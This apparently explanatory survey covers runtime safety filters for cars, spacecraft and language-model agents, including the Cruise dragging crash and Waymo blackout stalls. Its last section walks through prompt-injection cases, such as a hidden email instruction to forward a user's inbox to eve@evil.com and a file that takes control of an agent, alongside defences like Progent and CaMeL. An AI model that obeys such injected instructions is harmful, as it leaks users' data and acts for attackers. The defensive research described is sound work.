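A switching filter that checked ten times a second would have allowed full acceleration at 3 m/s and at 3.5 m/s, because the car could still have braked in time at the next check. The barrier filter intervenes earlier but more gently, which also avoids chattering. The parameter α sets how early it intervenes. With α = 10, it allows full acceleration at both speeds, almost like a switching filter. With α = 0.1, a car at 3 m/s already has to brake at 0.88 m/s².

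The function h has to describe the safe set, not just the constraint set. If h were the distance to the wall, its rate of change would be −x₂, which does not depend on the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. With the h in the table, full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command to choose, but finding a function with this property is the hard part for a real machine.

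### From a car to a spacecraft

In 2005, the DART spacecraft tried to meet a passive satellite without human help and collided with it after a series of faults. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) mentions the accident in its account of STARS, a three-year AFRL research programme on satellites controlled by neural networks. Spacecraft already have a crude form of runtime assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the spacecraft charges from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. This protects the spacecraft but interrupts its mission, so the STARS researchers wanted a filter that could correct a bad command and let the mission continue.

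Engineers call the approaching spacecraft the deputy and its target the chief. Let x be the deputy's height above the chief, y its distance ahead along the orbit and z its distance to the side. Close to a chief in a circular orbit, the deputy approximately obeys the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + Fₓ/m

y″ = −2nx′ + F_y/m

z″ = −n²z + F_z/m

One prime means a rate of change, and two primes mean an acceleration. F is the thrust in each direction, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the chief's angular speed around the Earth. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a 12-kilogram deputy and an n of 0.001027 radians per second, which is one orbit every 102 minutes.

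Unlike a car, a deputy can't make itself safe by stopping. If it stood still 100 metres above the chief and turned off its thrusters, these equations predict that it would drift another 55 metres up within ten minutes. A parking orbit is a better backup. Without thrust, the second equation implies that y′ + 2nx stays constant. If the deputy first makes this quantity zero, the first equation becomes x″ = −n²x, so the deputy swings regularly up and down, tracing an ellipse twice as long as it is high once per orbit of the Earth. If the ellipse surrounds the chief, the deputy can circle it without using fuel or hitting it. The equations are approximate, so a real deputy would eventually need small corrections.

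The STARS researchers also required the deputy to slow down as it approached, and to stay on a path that would miss the chief if the thrusters failed. Other limits kept the deputy's sensors pointed away from the Sun, its battery charged and its antenna in contact with the ground. They enforced most of these with barrier conditions. Some limits, such as total fuel use, do not fit that form, so they added a switching filter to enforce those.

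A tumbling target is harder to dock with because the deputy has to match its rotation and then grasp it with a robot arm. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem among three filters, for the spacecraft's movement, orientation and arm. Each filter treats the corrected commands from the filters before it as known inputs, so none has to solve the whole problem. Together they keep the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and stop the arm from hitting its own base. The researchers report that the system operated safely in a detailed simulator with targets tumbling at various rates.

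### Training with and without a filter

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained with a filter comes to depend on it. They trained 880 agents by reinforcement learning, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two or three dimensions. Each filter either switched to a backup or corrected the command, and used either a stored safe set or simulations of the backup run during operation. After training, they tested every agent 100 times with its filter and 100 times without.

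In the docking tasks, the deputy started at rest 100 to 150 metres from the chief and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from the chief. On these figures, the limit at 20 metres is 0.24 m/s, so a deputy could count as crashed even if the filter correctly enforced its specification, which did not quite match the definition of a crash.

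The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with filters that used a stored safe set. The agents learned with PPO, which learns from the behaviour of the current policy. The first two groups trained without a filter, and where the table gives their results with a filter, it is the correcting filter.

| Training | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps over a limit per run without filter |
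|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 126 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 68% | 69% | 1 |
| Correcting filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Correcting filter, penalty for each intervention | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Switching filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 |

Agents trained with the correcting filter and no penalty did best with the filter and worst without it. They had learned to fly too fast and rely on the filter to slow them down. Adding a penalty raised their docking rate without the filter to 80%, but they still broke a limit on an average of 153 steps per run, so the docking rate alone doesn't show much of their dependence on the filter. Agents trained with the switching filter and a penalty hardly needed the filter after training. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference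 to when the filters intervene. A switching filter acts only at the last moment, so the agent explores more of the task by itself, while a correcting filter keeps steering it away from the limits.

The researchers concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. The result varied even among agents that differed only in their random starting values. In three dimensions, agents trained with the correcting filter and a penalty docked in 89% of runs with or without the filter.

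In the detailed results, intervening early also led to many unnecessary corrections. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty broke a limit about once per run. The switching filter intervened on these agents about once per run, but the correcting filter changed 135 of their 794 commands. Most of these changes were nuisance interventions, although they were small and barely affected the docking rate. In three dimensions, the correcting filter that simulated its backup did much worse. It intervened on every step, and agents that docked in 80% of runs without it docked in 3% with it.

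Some agents learned from the filter's corrected command as if it had been their own. Those trained with PPO almost never docked, which agrees with Phan and colleagues' finding that a network has to train on its own mistakes. Agents trained with the other algorithm, SAC, docked in at most 11% of runs under any method, partly because the researchers reused rewards designed for PPO. The docking results are therefore weak evidence about filters for SAC.

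Hamilton and colleagues conclude that well-chosen penalties matter more than a filter during training. In a simulator, where crashes do no damage, penalties alone worked about as well as any other approach. If the agent has to learn on a real machine, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent each time the filter intervenes.

A newer experiment is more favourable to filters. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents chose each command and how long to wait before the next one, aiming to wait as long as possible. When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty from training, the average wait fell from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor drone. They removed both together, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from the filter.

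### Tests on hardware

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested a filter on ASTROS, a spacecraft test platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A person with a joystick gave the platform potentially unsafe commands, and the filter overrode them when necessary to keep the platform pointing within a set angle of a target direction. The filter needed about a millisecond for each decision, which was fast enough because the platform updated its commands only about ten times a second. However, this was a switching filter and it controlled pointing, so the test provides little evidence about how a correcting filter would perform in a docking.

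To test how several spacecraft move relative to one another, the STARS researchers built a laboratory where small drones stand in for satellites. Software makes the drones follow the paths satellites would take in orbit, scaled down to fit the room. The drones are useful for testing the software and the communication between vehicles, but they use their own propellers and flight controls, so they can't show how real thrusters would behave. Hobbs and colleagues explain that launches are so expensive that many organisations won't try experimental control software in orbit. The programme also ran timing tests on processors designed for spacecraft, which are usually much less powerful than those used on the ground.

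### When no command is good enough

The optimisation works only if some available command satisfies every condition. Suppose the car is at the edge of its safe set at 4 m/s, and the wet road limits its braking to 0.8 m/s². The condition requires braking at 1 m/s², so the problem has no solution, and the designer must decide beforehand what the filter does in that case. Conditions can also conflict with each other. Turning a solar panel towards the Sun to save the battery might also point a sensor at the Sun. The prototype STARS control panel lets the operator rank the limits by priority, which settles such conflicts, but the filter then no longer guarantees the lower-ranked limits.

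Disturbances cause a similar problem. Suppose a tailwind can add up to 0.1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. Tightening the condition by 0.1 doesn't work, because at the edge of the safe set it would require braking at 1.1 m/s², and the car can brake at only 1 m/s². The engineer has to shrink the safe set instead, by assuming that full braking slows the car by only 0.9 m/s². The new function is h = −1.8x₁ − x₂², and at 3 m/s the filter now requires braking at 0.1 m/s² where it previously allowed slight acceleration.

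Like other safety filters, a barrier filter relies on the primary controller to complete the task. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a study in which a language model improved docking controllers by trial and error, used a barrier filter to keep the spacecraft out of a forbidden zone around its target. The study calls the filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a bad enough controller can still miss the dock.

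The largest obstacle is finding h. A full description of a docking spacecraft takes 13 numbers: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation. Exact grid methods can handle only about six. Proving the neural network safe without a filter is hard for the same reason. STARS researchers and a group at Stanford proved that a spacecraft controlled by one docking network, starting anywhere in a limited region, would always reach the chief and never crash into it, but their proof covered only two dimensions.

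### Learning the safe set

One response is to train a neural network to estimate the safe set. For each state and command, the network predicts the smallest margin from failure that the system would have if it executed the command and then acted as safely as possible. During training, it learns to predict roughly the smaller of the current margin and its own estimate for the next state. The filter allows a command if its predicted margin is above a threshold, and otherwise uses the command with the largest predicted margin.

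*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) did this for a simulated docking with all 13 variables. The spacecraft docked in 98.88% of runs and collided in under 1%, and the controller took 16 milliseconds per step, which makes real-time use plausible. A controller that planned by conventional optimisation docked in 83% of runs and took more than 12 seconds per step. The measured collision rate is not a guarantee, and even one collision in several hundred dockings would be too many for spacecraft that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

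A learned network is most likely to be wrong in situations that were rare in its training data, so a fixed threshold may be too low in those situations. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold during operation. After each step, the filter compares the predicted margin with a new estimate based on what happened next. It records how far the predictions exceeded these estimates and uses the record to set an extra margin. The user chooses an acceptable error rate. If the rate is 20%, each error makes the filter stricter and each correct prediction relaxes it by a quarter as much, so errors settle at about one step in five. Unlike the conformal shield for TaxiNet, the method does not need operating conditions to match those of its test data.

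The adaptive threshold was tested on two simulated cars that steered by camera images. The first had to avoid two obstacles, and random disturbances altered its steering in some runs. The average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600, fell from 19.9 without a filter to 4.8 with a fixed threshold and 1.7 with the adaptive one. The second car had a harder task, which was to reach as many goals as it could in 1,000 steps.

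| Filter on the second car | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 20% error rate | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 10% error rate | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter clearly improved on the fixed one, but both cut the number of goals reached by about 80% or more. The count of unsafe steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the network was evaluated partly by its own estimates. A step counted as unsafe if the network estimated that the margin was too low, not if the car hit something.

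Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the predictions are too optimistic in the long run, but it does not certify that the learned backup is safe. The limit is looser over short periods. With their settings and a target of 20%, their formula allows an error rate of up to about 22% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100, and the errors could all occur in a row. They point out that a filter can carry what it has learned from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate it for later ones. This suits a warehouse robot that can survive a few bumps much better than a spacecraft, whose first error may lead to a collision.

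## Driverless cars and the problem of a safe fallback

A spacecraft can wait in a parking orbit and a taxiing aircraft can stop, but a car in traffic has no fallback as dependable. If it stops, it may block an ambulance or another driver may hit it. Even while it drives well, its safety depends partly on other road users. Engineers therefore have to decide what behaviour to assume from them, and what the car should do when it cannot go on.

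### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed mathematical driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The paper begins with a car on a busy highway that has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If those drivers behave badly enough, the car cannot avoid a crash, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot. A shield that treated other drivers as opponents, as the water tank's shield treats the people drawing water, would therefore never let the car leave.

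RSS relies instead on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver allows for other people's mistakes, but only for reasonable ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into five rules:

- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
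- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a gap large enough for the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car takes a moment to respond. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a while it is still responding, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

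Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows how this minimum changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---:|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
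| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these numbers. If the rear car allows for braking of up to 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², and the rear car accelerates as much as the rules permit before it responds, the rear car hits the front car at about 6 m/s. The rear car can measure its own braking ability but not that of the car ahead.

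Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A very high b_max would make the assumption almost always true, but each car would then have to treat the one in front as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should choose the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate only within the limit during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision works like the safe-set argument for the car and the wall. The car calculates a limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind, since speeding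 up could conflict with braking for the car ahead.

### Never to blame, but still in a crash

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say is impossible. There would be no crashes if all road users obeyed the rules and stayed within the assumptions, but driverless cars share the road with people who do neither. The fifth rule therefore requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so safely, even when another road user is at fault.

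*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for expressing its rules as equations of motion without formalising them in logic, which makes it impossible to derive their logical consequences. It offers a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. It also treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that the rules for following distance prevent collisions along the direction of travel, but the proof does not cover sideways movements.

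RSS also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings accurately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately by requiring at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs some way to end a trip it can't complete. The industry calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition, a term defined in SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. The term means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

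Robotaxis from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had several fallbacks, depending on how much had failed. With a minor fault, the car kept driving and went in for repair later. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the main system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

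This scale ranks fallbacks by what the car can still do, but the right choice also depends on what is around the car. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, unless someone is trapped under the car. To choose correctly, the car must perceive its surroundings accurately just when something has gone wrong. This makes the fallback much harder to verify than a system that only has to brake before hitting a wall.

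### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. It later filed the report, which included a partly redacted copy of the analysis, with its California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

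The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table lists the events as Exponent and Koopman reconstruct them, timed in seconds before and after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car starts tracking her |
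| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a fault in its wheel movement |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would enter the car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead.

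Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. But it concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figure, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the car would have had to start braking. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop. He also criticises it for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, when California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

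The second movement is much harder to excuse. The software used its latest tracking data to work out where an impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore recorded a side collision, after which the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

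The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The fallback worked as specified, but it relied on a false picture of the scene. This was also a common-cause failure, because the same poor tracking left the car with an unidentified object in front of it and then led it to choose the wrong manoeuvre. A different safeguard limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made the wheels turn at different rates, and the car treated this as a malfunction and stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

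According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the published analysis gives little justification for having the car pull over instead of staying put, beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it moved again.

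In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software. The recall record, *Cruise Llc*, lists 950 affected vehicles. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the company's driverless permits, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. The Nissan had caused it, but that did not explain why Cruise's own car had moved after it stopped.

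### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lets its cars ask people for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

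Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests for help an hour. They can keep up with 500, but at 900 an hour the queue grows by 300 every hour, so a car that requests help after the first hour waits half an hour. Staffing that seems ample when cars need help one at a time can therefore be far too low when a single event leaves the whole fleet needing help.

The connection may also have failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, whereas Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. In either case, the power cut had weakened the backup that the cars depended on.

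Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios put Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000, so some cars must have stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

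If a filter's only requirement were to avoid collisions, none of this would count as a failure, because a stationary car meets that requirement even when it keeps an ambulance from reaching a patient.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. It then began sending the fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to its larger scale. This should shorten the queue, but it also means the cars make more of these decisions without a human check.

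Outside experts wanted more than a software update. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman said that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

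The problem persisted into the summer, when Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. San Francisco's mayor asked the state for stricter standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). That order was separate from the power cut.

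### When every manoeuvre is safe but the trip fails

A monitor can also check whether a command would leave the car able to finish its trip. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in a highway simulator. Each trip had required checkpoints, forbidden areas and limited fuel. The researchers introduced faults into the high-level commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste too much fuel, even if it never came near another vehicle.

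Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would break a driving-safety limit or could no longer complete the mission, and a fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The table compares this method with others over 108 simulated runs each. "Faults detected" is the rate at which a method detected that the mission had become infeasible.

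| Method | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Mission check on the current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission check on predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros for Simplex and ORCA were inevitable because neither receives information about checkpoints or fuel. In the fourth row, checking the current state caught many of the faults but saved no more missions, because by the time it did, it was often too late to recover.

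ORCA intervened almost 50 times per run, and the car completed slightly fewer missions than it did with no safeguard. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it does not prove that the interventions caused failures, but they did not help the car finish.

Predicting more steps ahead made the mission monitor more effective and less intrusive. With one step of prediction, the car completed 52% of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times per run. In a smaller test where a neural network chose the commands, the monitor raised the completion rate over 36 runs from 28% to 75%.

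The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands when there was no fault, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures are rough, because the completion rates in this test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which their method failed. The fallback activated in all 30 but was not enough. In 24, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, so most of the failures involved unsafe driving and not just a missed goal. Dense traffic played a part in 21. The researchers conclude that the car now needs a stronger fallback and the ability to plan a new route more than it needs better detection.

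## Enforcing rules on software agents built on language models

A software agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions for sending mail, running commands or paying bills. The model is the primary controller and proposes a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments. A separate program, the safety filter, permits, changes or refuses the call. Refusal is a workable backup for most software agents because refusing to send an email usually causes no harm, whereas stopping a car in traffic can.

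Most of this research concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. The model receives everything as text and can mistake the attacker's instructions for its user's. Nobody can yet prove that a model will resist every such attack. But a tool call has a fixed format, so an ordinary program can check it the same way every time.

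### Following one email through the check

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The list says to summarise the user's 20 latest emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. By then, the agent's policy includes these two rules:

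```
allow read_emails when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"
```

Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction and proposes a call to `send_email` with Eve's address and the inbox as arguments. Progent looks up the rules for that tool, checking those that forbid calls before those that allow them. It finds no rules for `send_email`, so it blocks the call by default and returns an error message that prompts the agent to try something else. The agent then proposes to post the summary to "alice", the user's own Slack name. This matches the second rule, so Progent allows the call and the user gets the summary.

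A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, which is risky because an injected email might persuade it to allow `send_email`. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that settles whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

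A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change that only narrows the set of permitted calls, such as limiting Slack messages to one recipient, is automatic. Any other change, such as adding a new tool, needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set can therefore never grow without approval, but they do not prove that the initial policy is correct or that the approver is careful.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with injected attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as good at its tasks. However, the approver in this test accepted every change to the policy, so the theorem placed no limit on the policy, and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When the first policy stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and when a careful person reviewed the policies, none did. Only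 6% of the updates needed approval, so such a review would take little of a user's time.

On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all the attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that changes only the agent's written answer. It also warns that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver's comparison guards against this, but only if the approver refuses bad requests. Shi and colleagues add that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that makes a shopping agent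 favour one seller's product.

Checking a call against fixed rules takes very little time. In a small test of a similar filter, *AgentWall* (2026) measured an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, while the tools typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to run. Progent's updates take longer, because each can require one or two further calls to a language model.

### Rules with triggers and responses

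Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users attach a rule to an event. For example, a user who regularly sends money to a son called Bob may want to avoid paying some other Bob by mistake:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the filter checks the recipient and, if they are not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"), pauses and prompts the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the language model reconsider its plan. Somebody must write the check, `is_to_family_member`, as an ordinary Python function. Wang and colleagues define the rule language precisely but do not prove that such functions are correct.

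The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first kind writes and runs code. It received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories from the RedCode-Exec benchmark and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 programs the rules missed, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for, which puts the detection rate at about 91%. The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a nuisance intervention.

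The second agent controlled a household robot. It carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third, a self-driving system, obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic rule, crashed or got stuck. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average for the code and robot agents, whose runs lasted about 25 and 10 seconds respectively.

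Wang and colleagues based the rules on descriptions of the same risks that the benchmarks test. The perfect scores therefore show that the language can express such rules, but not that the rules would catch a risk nobody had listed.

### Tracking where data came from

A tool call can satisfy every rule about its form and still contain an address that an attacker supplied. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, therefore records the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends CaMeL's design.

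Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. A "privileged" model, which receives the request but not the channel's contents, writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns only an address. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.

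An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never receives the post. The attacker might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. So before the message is sent, a policy function checks the address's label and can refuse a recipient taken from untrusted text.

CaMeL relies on this separation and these checks for protection, without a formal proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent based on the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

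Two other attacks succeeded with the checks off because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. To do this, the privileged model wrote a loop that could call any of the tools as the file instructed. This gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent, which the separation was meant to prevent.

The same paper reports near-perfect security for a newer system, RANDORI, with no loss of completed tasks. It also finds that a few cases, such as a payment based on instructions in a document, recur as failures or exclusions across four independent systems. If the user has told the agent to follow the payment instructions on a bill, knowing that the account number came from the bill doesn't show whether the bill is genuine.

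Some of the tasks lost under CaMeL are easier to recover. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without having seen it, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, finds these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance, but they only have to be written once for each set of tools.

The choice of policy matters too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo using the same enforcement program. An information-flow policy blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. A provenance policy checks the origin of a call's arguments, so it can still allow a call with acceptable arguments after the agent has read such content. The paper also corrects AgentDojo's scoring, which counts some attacks as successful when the agent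 attempts the harmful call, even if the filter blocks it. Shi and colleagues had to correct one task's results by hand for the same reason.

### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the call in question. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the complete program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite-state model, and a model checker tests rules such as

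AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A value is tainted if it depends on untrusted data, so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted.

In one example, a company's security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan lacks an approval step, CaMeL might run a long analysis and fail only at the end. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and shows the language model the path that breaks the rule, so the model can add the missing step.

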